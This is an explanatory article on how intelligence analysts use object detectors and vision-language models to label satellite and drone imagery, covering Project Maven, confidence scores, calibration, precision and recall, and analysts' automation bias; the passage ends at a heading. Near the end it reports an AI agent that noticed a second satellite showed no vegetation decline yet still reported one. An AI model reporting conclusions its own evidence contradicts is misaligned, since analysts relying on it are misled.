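# Human judgment and bias when intelligence analysts use image recognition software to label imagery

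## What the software does and what the analyst decides

Imagery analysis is the study of pictures of the earth taken from satellites, aircraft and drones to work out what is on the ground and what people are doing there. Governments use it to follow troop movements, watch missile sites, verify treaties, choose military targets and assess damage after floods and earthquakes. In the United States the lead agency is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). It has over 15,000 staff at more than 200 sites in 20 countries, its deputy director told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026). The armed services also have their own imagery analysts. Practitioners call the wider field of imagery and maps geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT.

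US law distinguishes "imagery" from "imagery intelligence." Imagery is the likeness itself, with its position data, while imagery intelligence is the information that people derive by interpreting the likeness alongside other material. The National System for Geospatial Intelligence's *Geospatial Intelligence (GEOINT) Basic Doctrine* (2018) illustrates the difference with a picture of some buildings. The picture is imagery, and the finding that the buildings belong to a factory for a particular kind of weapon is imagery intelligence.

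Interpreting images is only part of an imagery analyst's job. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Professional Certification Imagery Analysis* (2025) gives interpretation 28% of the weight in its standard for analysts. Research in earlier reports and other sources gets 25%, knowing what each sensor can collect and how to request it gets 24%, and writing up the result gets 23%.

### What the images show

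Most of the sensors are electro-optical: they record light or heat coming from the ground and send out no signal of their own. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA Capabilities Guide* (2025) describes the main types. A panchromatic image resembles a black-and-white photograph and can be very detailed, down to the shadows that reveal an object's shape. A multispectral sensor records several bands of the spectrum separately, and the simplest result is a colour picture. An infrared sensor records infrared radiation that a surface emits or reflects and displays it in shades of grey. An engine that has just been running may stand out from cold ones beside it. Bad weather degrades all of these, and those that depend on sunlight are of little use at night.

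Radar sends out radio waves and builds an image from the echoes, so it works day or night and in almost any weather. Images from the usual kind, synthetic aperture radar (SAR), do not look like photographs, and reading them is a separate skill. Smooth tarmac comes out dark, for example, and a parked aircraft can appear as a cluster of bright points.

The imagery also depends on the vehicle that carries the sensor. A satellite can photograph territory that no aircraft could safely enter, but it has only limited chances to capture any one place. A drone can stay overhead for many hours, but its field of view is narrow, so it produces a lot of video of a small area.

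Somebody then has to look at all of this imagery, which is hard partly because the objects are tiny and their owners may be hiding them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told the news site The Cipher Brief in 2025 that a traveller's face fills about 80% of an airport passport camera's view, while the object NGA wants fills about 0.02% of a satellite image.

Much of the work of examining imagery is also repetitive. Susan Kalweit, a former director of analysis at NGA, estimated that analysts may spend as much as half their time on familiar activity in places already under watch, and less than a tenth on unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places, which she thought was the best use of a human brain (Lopez, *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*). NGA's current director expects the agency's data intake to more than triple by fiscal year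 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*).

### Four steps from a picture to a judgment

Suppose an analyst has a fresh image of a military airfield. Getting from the image to something worth telling a policymaker takes four steps.

1. Detection: something on the parking area stands out from the concrete around it.
2. Classification: the thing is an aircraft, and not a fuel truck or a shed.
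3. Identification: the aircraft is of a given type, say an Il-76, a four-engined Russian-built transport.
4. Judgment: the aircraft arrived overnight at a field that normally has none, with military vehicles drawn up beside it, and the analyst concludes that a unit is probably deploying.

Someone inspecting the aircraft in person could settle the first three but not the fourth, because the same Il-76 might be delivering flood relief. The fourth depends on what is normal at the airfield, what other sources report, and what the people there intend.

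Software now routinely does detection and coarse classification, but identification is patchier. In *Sensing the Threat*, which argues for much faster adoption, Pierson (2026), another former NGA analysis director, notes that for analysis it is often enough to know that an object is a tank or a truck. Choosing a target can require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Software can learn that distinction only from large numbers of finely labelled examples, which are hard to get and go out of date as an adversary modifies or disguises its equipment.

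Official vocabulary does not follow these four steps neatly. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's (NGA) public account of its programmes, describes software that detects, identifies and characterises objects, but does not state how specific the identification is. NGA officials often use the phrase "positive identification", which means something stronger than naming a type. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, Whitworth uses it for distinguishing enemy from non-enemy and combatant from non-combatant, and wants corroboration from further sources before anyone briefs a commander. That is already a judgment on the scheme above, so a reader who takes a software label for a positive identification has skipped a step.

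People still carry out the fourth step, though the division of work between analysts and software is changing. Kalweit's analysts welcomed help with spotting change, naming objects and suggesting alternative hypotheses, but they did not want a machine to state what an activity meant. Whitworth wanted the software to go beyond known objects and flag anomalies, such as a truck where none should be or a weapons plant that has suddenly gone quiet. NGA has also been testing multimodal models, which connect images with text and can be questioned in ordinary language. These models can produce an interpretation, but the analyst is still responsible for it. Pierson points out that analysts answer personally for judgments that may lead to military action.

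It is hard to say how much of the work software has taken over. Markham says automated tools do about 30% of "basic analytic work" but does not define the term. Pierson complains that analysts still mostly scan images, pick out objects and assess change by hand. Both can be right, since an agency can automate a third of its simplest tasks and leave most of its analysts working much as before. There is also disagreement about whether software should routinely process images before analysts see them.

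### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

The best-documented software of this kind began with a Department of Defense memorandum of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. In it, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered a new team to apply computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, to drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The first products were to be "object detection, classification, and alerts". Detection and classification are the first two steps, and alerts call an analyst's attention to the result. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team started with six members.

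Project Maven's early ambitions were fairly modest. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, the team's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, said its immediate focus was 38 classes of object. According to the article, the data coming in to analysts included millions of hours of video. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

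In January 2023 NGA took over the part of Maven that deals with imagery. The name now covers two systems, and it is easy to mix them up:

- NGA Maven is the computer vision programme. It produces the detections, in the millions, and passes them to other tools. Markham reported over 30,000 active users in March 2026, up from the 20,000 that Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, had announced ten months earlier.
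- The Maven Smart System is a platform from the company Palantir. As Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, describes it, the platform fuses object detections from drone video and satellite images with troop records, logistics and other data for commanders. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said in Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

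The two counts should not be added together, since the same person may well use both systems. The difference between the systems matters for bias because a label can be passed on to other people. An officer who sees an aircraft symbol on a Maven Smart System map may be several steps removed from the image and from any analyst who checked it.

Use of the platform grew quickly during the US war with Iran that began in February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, Harper reports. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

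Nearly all the public figures are about speed and scale. Markham relays reports from military commands that NGA Maven has cut the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. Whitworth also gives a figure of 80%, but for the fall in the software's processing delay over one year. He told the 2025 symposium that a 20-person targeting cell using both Maven systems had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how often the labels were right, which has to be measured separately. It isn't getting easier to find out, either. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts are urging the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish the kind of information its predecessor used to supply.

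Other countries have developed similar software. Pierson describes a Chinese system that tracks vessels in the South China Sea by combining satellite images with ships' own position broadcasts and coastal sensors. It flags unusual loitering, changes of formation and new construction. According to Pierson, the system's advantage comes from watching continuously, and it doesn't need to classify every ship perfectly. The account relies on open-source reporting and is meant to warn American readers, so it is better evidence of what the system is for than of how well it works.

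### Ten thousand tiles

In a hypothetical case, an agency wants to find transport aircraft in a large set of satellite images. Software cuts the images into 10,000 small tiles and processes them one at a time. Of these tiles, 100 contain a transport aircraft. Where the software finds something that resembles one, it marks the place. This mark, called a detection, comes with the label "transport aircraft" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. An analyst then accepts, corrects or rejects the label.

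The software can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a detection where the named object is not there, as when the software has marked a long white roof or a bomber instead. A miss is an object that is there but that the software did not mark. An analyst sees false alarms on the screen and has at least a chance of rejecting them, but can find misses only by searching the tiles that the software left blank. Here that means searching most of the 10,000 tiles, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

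Both definitions depend on knowing what is really in the tile. The answer that people treat as correct when they train or test the software is called ground truth. In the invented case, the ground truth is exact because the case stipulates it. In practice, it is usually a label from another person looking at the same sort of image. If that person mistakes an inflatable decoy for an aircraft, software that correctly ignores the decoy will be scored as having missed an aircraft.

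### Bias in the software and bias in the person

Every detector makes mistakes, but it is biased only if those mistakes fall systematically on certain places, objects, sensors or conditions rather than being scattered. A detector that finds nearly all the aircraft parked on bare concrete but misses most of those parked on snow is biased, and an agency that uses it to watch northern airfields will miss many more aircraft than the overall results suggest.

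Human bias here means a systematic error in how a person uses the software's answer. Automation bias is relying on the software more than its accuracy warrants, either by accepting its false alarms or by overlooking what it missed. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting correct advice from the software. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer shown. For example, if the software labels a bomber "transport aircraft", the analyst may spend the time deciding which transport it is.

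An experiment can in principle separate the software's errors from its influence on analysts. Systematic errors that appear when the software runs without an analyst come from the software. If analysts label the same tiles with and without seeing the software's labels, any difference in their answers is due to its influence. The two problems need different remedies. New training images may fix the software's errors on snow, but they will not stop a tired analyst from accepting its labels without checking them.

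The two biases also reinforce each other. Users of a detector that does well on bare concrete for months have good reason to relax, but they carry that trust over to snow, where it is not deserved. Analysts' errors can in turn enter the software through its training data. People have supplied Maven's labels from the start, and one of NGA's stated objectives is to convert analysts' structured observations, the records they make in a fixed format as they work, into training labels. This is sensible because analysts know the material and finely labelled images are scarce. But suppose the software leaves an aircraft on snow unmarked, and the analyst, seeing no mark, records the airfield as empty. That record becomes a training label, and the next version of the software learns that such a scene contains no aircraft.

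If the agency then draws its test images from the same records, the test will count the miss as a correct answer. The measured error rate can go down while the software gets no better at finding aircraft in snow. To catch the mistake, the agency needs ground truth from people who have not seen the software's answer, or from a source other than the image.

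## How the software produces a label and a confidence score

The usual software for this work is an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it from a fixed list of categories. Almost all current detectors are neural networks, which perform long sequences of arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights using images that people have labelled, so nobody has to write a rule for what a transport aircraft looks like from above. The label an analyst sees therefore depends on how other people labelled other images.

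### Learning from labelled images

Labellers draw a box around each object of interest and pick a category for it, across thousands of images or more. This is expensive at an intelligence agency's scale. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says Maven has generated millions of labels, and its AI page also reports a planned labelling effort worth more than $700 million, probably spread over several years.

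Software now drafts some image labels. In *RRS-10K*, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 10,738 overhead images of military sites. The language model GPT-5.4 described the objects that stood out in each image, a second model drew boxes to match the descriptions, and people corrected the boxes. This is faster than drawing the boxes from scratch, but the people correcting them start from the software's answer.

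The training program runs through the labelled images many times. For each image, the network produces its own boxes and labels. The program compares them with the labellers' and computes the loss, a single number that grows with the errors. For categories, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the score the network gave the labeller's category. If the network scored "transport aircraft" at 0.79 and the labeller chose that category, the loss is −ln 0.79, or 0.24. If the labeller chose "bomber", which the network scored at only 0.18, the loss is 1.71. The program then works out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, and changes them all slightly. Misplaced boxes also add to the loss, so the same procedure trains the network to place boxes more accurately.

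The correction always moves the software towards whatever the labeller wrote, even when it is wrong. When very few of the examples show aircraft on snow, very few of the corrections involve snow.

### From a new image to boxes on the screen

After training, the weights stay fixed, and engineers call each run on new imagery "inference". The software first cuts the image into tiles at full resolution, because a satellite image can be tens of thousands of pixels wide, while detectors commonly accept inputs of around a thousand. Shrinking the whole image to fit would lose too much detail. An Il-76 has a wingspan of about 50 metres, so it is roughly 170 pixels across in an image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres. Shrinking that image from 20,000 pixels wide to 1,000 would leave the aircraft about 8 pixels across.

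Tiles usually overlap, because a clean cut could leave a wing in one tile and the tail in the next. The overlap has to be wider than the largest object on the list, and a setting that suits trucks will slice up ships. (The invented case of 10,000 tiles ignores overlap to keep the counting simple.)

The network then proposes candidate boxes in each tile, often thousands of them, and most cover only bare concrete or grass. It scores every candidate for every category. A single aircraft typically gets a cluster of candidates, each shifted by a few pixels, and an aircraft in the overlap between two tiles gets two clusters, so the software has to merge the duplicates.

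Merging relies on a measure of overlap called intersection over union, which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes that are each 100 pixels square, with one shifted 20 pixels to the right, share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. The usual procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, such as 0.5. It then repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains.

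Merging overlapping boxes can cause errors in aircraft counts. When aircraft stand close together at an angle to the image, upright boxes around them overlap heavily, and the software may delete one aircraft's box as a duplicate. Many systems also merge boxes separately for each category, so one aircraft can keep two boxes, "transport aircraft" and "bomber", and an analyst counting in haste may count it twice. Some newer detectors are trained to produce a single box per object and skip the merging step.

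Finally, the software applies a threshold to the confidence scores. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the best results on test images of the known categories, and the software discards every candidate that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a tile whose best candidate scored 0.49 reaches the analyst without a label, just like a tile of empty grass.

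A confidence threshold that suits one detector may be useless for another. *WasteBench* (2026), a test of software that spots rubbish in aerial and other images, applied a threshold of 0.25 to several detectors that had not been trained on the test's categories. One of them, YOLOE, was usually right about the objects it marked but marked very few, because most of its scores fell below 0.25.

### Turning raw outputs into scores

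For each candidate box the network produces one raw output per category. It can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means a closer match to what the network learned for that category. Suppose a box in the airfield image gets 4.0 for transport aircraft, 2.5 for bomber and 1.0 for airliner. A standard way to turn these into scores is the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

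Here $z_i$ is the raw output for category $i$, $p_i$ is its score, and $e$ is about 2.718. Raising $e$ to each raw output gives 54.6, 12.2 and 2.7, which add up to 69.5. Dividing each by that total gives 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, which sum to 1 apart from rounding. The analyst sees "transport aircraft, 0.79".

Every softmax score depends on the whole list of categories, so adding a category can change the scores for the same image. Suppose the agency adds "tanker" to the list. Russia's Il-78 tanker is a version of the Il-76, so the raw output for tanker on the same box might also be 4.0. If the other raw outputs stay the same, the total rises to 124.1 and the score for transport aircraft drops from 0.79 to 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the software no longer reports the detection.

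The alternative is to score each category separately with the sigmoid function, as many current detectors do:

$$\sigma(z_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

Each score still lies between 0 and 1, but the scores no longer have to add up to 1. Adding "tanker" as a label doesn't change the score for transport aircraft, and one box can score high for both. The table shows the results of applying the two formulas to the same raw outputs, and then to those outputs with 6 subtracted from each.

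| | Transport aircraft | Bomber | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Softmax scores | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Sigmoid scores | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Raw outputs, each 6 lower | −2.0 | −3.5 | −5.0 |
| Softmax scores | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Sigmoid scores | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The softmax scores do not move, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw outputs. A box that matches all three categories badly can get the same 0.79 as a box that matches one of them well. Sigmoid scores do register the drop. (The sigmoid scores in the upper half look oddly high because a network that trains with sigmoid scoring would learn to give the wrong categories raw outputs below zero.)

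Detectors that use softmax usually reduce this problem by adding a category for background. If background has a raw output of 0 in the lower half of the table, it gets 0.85 of the total and transport aircraft gets 0.12. This works well for grass and concrete because both are common in the training images.

Some detectors also estimate how likely a box is to contain any object and multiply that figure by the label's score, so a label score of 0.79 and an object score of 0.90 produce a displayed score of 0.71. An analyst who changes tools therefore can't assume that 0.8 means the same thing in both. With either formula, only testing can show whether labels scored 0.79 are right 79% of the time.

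### What the score leaves out

A detector can only choose among the categories on its list. If an aircraft's type was missing from the training images, the detector may not label it as background, because it still looks far more like an aircraft than like grass. The most similar known type can then score well above every other category. Sigmoid scoring does not reliably prevent this, because an unfamiliar aircraft with wings and engines like those of a known type can produce a high raw output for that type.

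In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) trained a classifier on ground-level photographs of 50 types of aircraft, then showed it another 50 types. Among the unfamiliar aircraft that received confidence scores of 0.9 or more, an ordinary cut-off on the score accepted 87% as known types. The figure was 48% with an older, weaker image-processing network. The stronger network was much better at identifying the types it had trained on, so an upgrade that improves the usual test results can make this error worse.

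Their remedy is to check instead whether the image lies close enough to training examples of the type the classifier picked. That cut the 87% to 7%, but it also rejected about 70% of the aircraft whose types *were* on the list, a loss that few agencies searching for aircraft could accept.

The software can also miss an unfamiliar object entirely. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) compared the scores that one detector gave to known objects, unknown objects and background in ordinary photographs. The gap between known objects and background was 0.53, but the gap between unknown objects and background was only 0.13, so a threshold high enough to hide the background will also hide many unknown objects. The software may therefore give a new type of aircraft the wrong label or not show it to the analyst at all, and it's hard to predict which.

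The label also omits the aircraft's purpose and the date of the image, for reasons unrelated to the list of categories. An Il-76 looks much the same to the network whatever it is carrying. An ordinary detector works on pixel values, while the time and place of collection are stored separately in the metadata. It can therefore return "transport aircraft, 0.79" for last year's image of the airfield as well as for this morning's. If the label is then copied to a map without its date, the reader can't tell how old it is.

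The score measures how well a patch of pixels matches a category, so it also can't show whether the object or the image is authentic. A convincing inflatable decoy can score as high as a real aircraft, and so can an aircraft pasted into the image. Checking where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it is a separate task.

### How a vision-language model writes a label

Multimodal models that answer questions about an image, like those NGA has been testing, are usually called vision-language models, and they produce labels differently. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe how they are usually built. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, an alignment module converts those into a form a language model can process alongside text, and the language model writes the answer. A user can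 ask "What aircraft are on the apron?" without anyone first defining a list of categories.

*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that adapted a general vision-language model to name ten types of vehicle and one geometric test object in radar (SAR) images from the 1990s, each with its target in the centre. The encoder splits each image into 100 patches. The language model then writes the name one piece at a time, choosing each piece from a vocabulary of about 32,000. It chooses using softmax, as a detector does, but compares fragments of text instead of categories.

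The model writes "ZSU-23-4", the name of a Soviet anti-aircraft vehicle, in seven pieces. If it got each piece right 99% of the time, it would get the whole name right about 93% of the time. Its actual accuracy was higher, around 98%, but at one stage of training it produced names like "D-72" and "D-214", apparently by mixing pieces of real ones. A detector that chooses from a fixed list can't make up names this way, though it can still pick the wrong type.

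The 98% figure calls for caution because most of the errors involved two vehicle types, the only two whose image files came from a particular conversion tool. The researchers suspect that the model may have picked up traces of file compression. A second version learned to write short captions, such as one saying that the T-72 is a tracked tank. When the researchers asked it whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, it nearly always answered with a caption from its training.

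Software can also split the task between two models. In *GeoVision Labeler* (Hacheme, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a description of the image and a second, text-only model matches the description to the user's categories. This method reached 93.2% accuracy on a two-way task about buildings with no special training. The second model receives only the description, so it cannot use any detail that the first model leaves out.

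### The confidence a vision-language model states

A detector computes a score for every box as part of producing the label, but a vision-language model that writes out box coordinates usually gives no score. *WasteBench* therefore left these models out of its ranking-based accuracy measure, because if every box gets a score of 1.0, the ranking depends on the order in which the model wrote the boxes. *Object Detection with Multimodal Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a review, describes an aerial system whose developers drop confidence scores from the comparison with ordinary detectors. Without scores, an agency can't set a threshold to see only the strongest detections, or lower it to catch more.

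One substitute is the softmax probability of the words in the answer, but this largely reflects how well each word fits the text so far, so it can be high even when the answer is wrong. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered "Four" for a photograph of three baseball players. It gave that word a probability of 0.92, even though its image encoder had picked out three separate regions.

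Developers can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a number. In *VL-Calibration* (2026), the model gives one confidence score for what it found in the image and another for its reasoning, and the software rescales both to a range of 0 to 1. It then combines them with a harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 give 0.45, where a plain average would give 0.6, so high confidence in the reasoning does less to offset low confidence in what the model found in the image.

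These numbers are still text that the model has generated. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the analysis that comes before them to test whether the confidence changed. For visual confidence, the change in analysis made little difference in roughly 64 to 73% of comparisons. After training with the *VL-Calibration* method, that share rose to 70–79%. A model that gives a confidence of 9 out of 10 after a careful description of wing shape may well have given the same score after a different description.

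### What these models can do with overhead imagery

Vision-language models are good at identifying what kind of place an image shows. Lai and colleagues tested 43 of them on their military images, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3 Flash had the best average score, 71%, and scored 88% on classifying scenes into subtypes, such as different kinds of radar site. The best results from any model were 64% for counting objects and 67% for inferring a facility's main use, a task close to an analyst's judgment.

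Scores in the same study were much lower for placing a box around the right object. GPT-5.4 did this correctly 50% of the time and the runner-up 26%, while many models scored close to zero. GPT-5.4 had also written the descriptions behind the test, which may have helped it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0 here but 65% on a similar task in *OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), so some models were probably giving coordinates in a form that the scoring did not expect. *GeoSolver* (2026) reports that commercial models nearly fail at placing boxes on overhead images, but the same formatting problem may also have lowered their scores. Its own specialised model placed 68% of boxes correctly on one test, even though a box had to overlap the true one by at least 0.75 to count.

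Precise placement does seem to be a persistent weakness. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 54 vision tasks, only a few of which used overhead imagery. For each task, the model had to write a program that draws the answer. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 65 points out of 100. All ten models scored between 14 and 36 points higher for getting the rough content right than for exact outlines.

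Telling similar objects apart is also hard. The best model in *OmniEarth* scored 63% on fine categories such as aircraft types, though the paper tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Ma and colleagues found that general-purpose models match or beat models built for overhead imagery on several tasks, but the specialised models are better at placing boxes around objects.

Vision-language models can undercount when an image contains many objects. *GeoScope* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B stayed within 15% of the true number for up to five objects but counted too few beyond that. Above 160 objects, its counts were 57% too low. Using small crops enlarged threefold kept the error within 21% for up to 160 objects, so cutting an image into pieces helps these models much as it helps a detector. In *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025), pairing vision-language models with a conventional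 detector, YOLOv8, cut the error in counting aircraft by 48% on average.

Open-vocabulary detectors are hybrids that return boxes and scores for whatever category names the user types in. With one, an agency could in theory search for a new type of aircraft the day it appeared. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested several without extra training, and the best found only about a quarter of the objects.

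In all the question-and-answer tests, a model may get the answer right without using the image. Fu and colleagues removed the images from their test and found that many specialised models did almost as well from the text alone. Dang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs*, found that language models with no image input could compete with vision-language models on existing tests of reasoning about overhead imagery. For an agency, the risk is greatest at famous sites. A model could use its training text to name the aircraft usually kept at a well-known base, and be wrong when something else has landed there.

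Newer models still have this problem. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models four decades of raw satellite data for 56 sites and asked how the land had changed. The models worked as agents, meaning they could write code, open files and view images. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, answering 85% of the answerable questions correctly in all three attempts, which is impressive given that it started from raw data. But on questions about what was on the ground or what had happened there, it got 81% right with the satellite data and 66% right without it. Four of the twelve models did worse on those questions with the data than without it.

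An agent of this kind could in principle check some of what a detector's score leaves out, since it can read the metadata and compare one sensor with another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by altering one satellite's data, mostly by scaling its values from 2018 onwards, and leaving the other satellites' data accurate. More than half of the previously correct answers became wrong. The agent blamed the instrument in only 3.5% of the wrong attempts. In one wrong attempt, it noted that a second satellite showed no significant decline in vegetation, but still reported a decline.

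## Measuring accuracy on the imagery that matters

An agency that wants to search northern airfields for transport aircraft needs to know how the software performs on northern airfields, where most tiles contain no aircraft. Public tests don't measure this, because their images usually come from other places and sensors. Those images also tend to be crowded with objects, since test builders gain little from labelling thousands of empty fields. The agency therefore has to run its own test. Calculating the scores is easy, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the test images and in errors in the answer key.

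### Running the test

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write down what counts as a correct answer. Someone has to decide whether an Il-78 tanker is a "transport aircraft", and whether half an aircraft at the edge of a tile counts, before anyone sees the results.
2. Draw tiles at random from the imagery that the agency is going to search. Leave out whole sites that appear in the training images, because last month's picture of an airfield is nearly the same picture as this month's. (If the software will only ever watch sites it trained on, new dates from those sites are a fair test.)
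3. Have people label the sample without seeing the software's output.
4. Run the software on the same tiles, at the threshold the analysts will use, and match its boxes to the people's boxes.
5. Count the hits, misses and false alarms.

Labelling from scratch is slow, but if people correct the software's boxes instead, its score will rise for no good reason.

A common rule for matching detections to real objects counts a detection as a hit if the label is right and the software's box and the reference box have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Each real object can match only one detection, so a second box on the same aircraft counts as a false alarm. Under this rule, small errors in position matter more when the object is small. If a truck measures 20 pixels by 10, a box of the right size that is three pixels off both horizontally and vertically has an intersection over union of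 only 0.42. It counts as both a false alarm and a miss, although any analyst looking at the screen would see that the software had found the truck.

Other matching rules are looser. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman, 2024), which tested people rather than software, accepted a mark if it covered more than 60% of the real object. Under this rule, a mark that covers the whole object passes even if it is three times the object's size, when its intersection over union is only 0.33. The looser rule suits an analyst who just needs to look in the right place, but measuring a wingspan from the box requires the strict one. Scores based on different matching rules are not comparable.

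### Precision and recall

Suppose that in the invented case the software marks 90 of the 100 tiles that contain a transport aircraft. It also puts a false alarm on 2% of the 9,900 empty tiles, which makes 198. Counting by tile, with at most one detection in each, gives this table:

| | Aircraft present | No aircraft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 90 hits | 198 false alarms | 288 |
| Not marked | 10 misses | 9,702 correctly left blank | 9,712 |
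| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real objects that the software marks, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, here 90 out of 288, or 31%.

The tool may be a good one even though more than two thirds of the tiles it flags are false alarms. The analyst looks at 288 tiles instead of 10,000 and still sees 90 of the 100 aircraft. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a missed aircraft would do, and on whether anyone will act on a detection without checking it.

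Plain accuracy, the share of all tiles that the software gets right, is nearly useless here. In the invented case it is 97.9%, but software that never marked anything would score 99%, because 99% of the tiles are empty. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues leave accuracy out of their analysis for this reason. They do report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 0.46. They point out that F1 suits tasks where both kinds of error matter equally. That is rarely true of intelligence work, so it is better to look at precision and recall separately.

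### Rare objects and false alarms

Now suppose that the software's developer tested it on 1,000 tiles, half of them with aircraft. With the same 90% recall and the same 2% of empty tiles falsely marked, the software would produce 450 hits and 10 false alarms, a precision of 98%. The same software has higher precision here because the developer's test has one empty tile for every tile with aircraft, while the real search has 99, and each empty tile is another chance for a false alarm.

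The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

where $r$ is recall, $f$ is the share of empty tiles that get a false alarm, and $b$ is the base rate, meaning how common the object is in the imagery (here, the share of tiles that contain one). The next table keeps $r$ at 90% and $f$ at 2% and changes only the base rate.

| Tiles with an aircraft | Hits in 10,000 tiles | False alarms | Precision |
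|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Anyone offered a precision of 98% should therefore ask how common the object was in the test, and can then estimate roughly what precision to expect in the real search. The estimate is rough because the developer's 2% false-alarm rate rests on ten false alarms among 500 empty tiles. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%, which at a base rate of 1% gives a precision between 20% and 49%. The estimate also assumes that the empty tiles in the test resemble those in the search, and an airfield full of bombers will produce many more false alarms than open desert.

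The same arithmetic underlies an argument about war at sea. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses why planners might accept cruder algorithms in the western Pacific than in a city. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, relays the reasoning that once civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, almost everything still there is hostile. If so, the base rate of hostile ships is close to 100%, and even a mediocre detector will have high precision. But that precision comes almost entirely from the assumption that civilian ships have left, which the detector does not check. If a fishing fleet has stayed, the base rate and the precision are both much lower.

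### Average precision

Precision and recall both change with the threshold. Lowering it turns some misses into hits and lets in more false alarms. Research papers therefore often report average precision, which summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. To calculate it, the tester sorts the detections from the highest confidence score to the lowest and works down the list, recalculating precision and recall at each one. Here is a tiny test with four real aircraft and five detections:

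| Score | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Hit | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Hit | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | False alarm | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Hit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | False alarm | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In its simplest form, average precision adds the precision at each hit, counts zero for each aircraft the software missed, and divides by the number of real aircraft. That gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. A perfect detector would score 1. Mean average precision is the same figure averaged over all the categories, and many tests also average over a series of overlap limits from 0.5 to 0.95. Some tests smooth the precision figures first, so two scoring programs can report slightly different values for identical detections.

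Average precision is useful for comparing detectors on the same tiles because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But it is a poor guide to how a detector will perform for an analyst, who works at one threshold, because a detector with higher average precision than another can still do worse at that threshold. Average precision also depends on the base rate, as precision does, so a detector that scores well on images crowded with targets can produce many false alarms in a search for something rare.

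### Counting what the software missed

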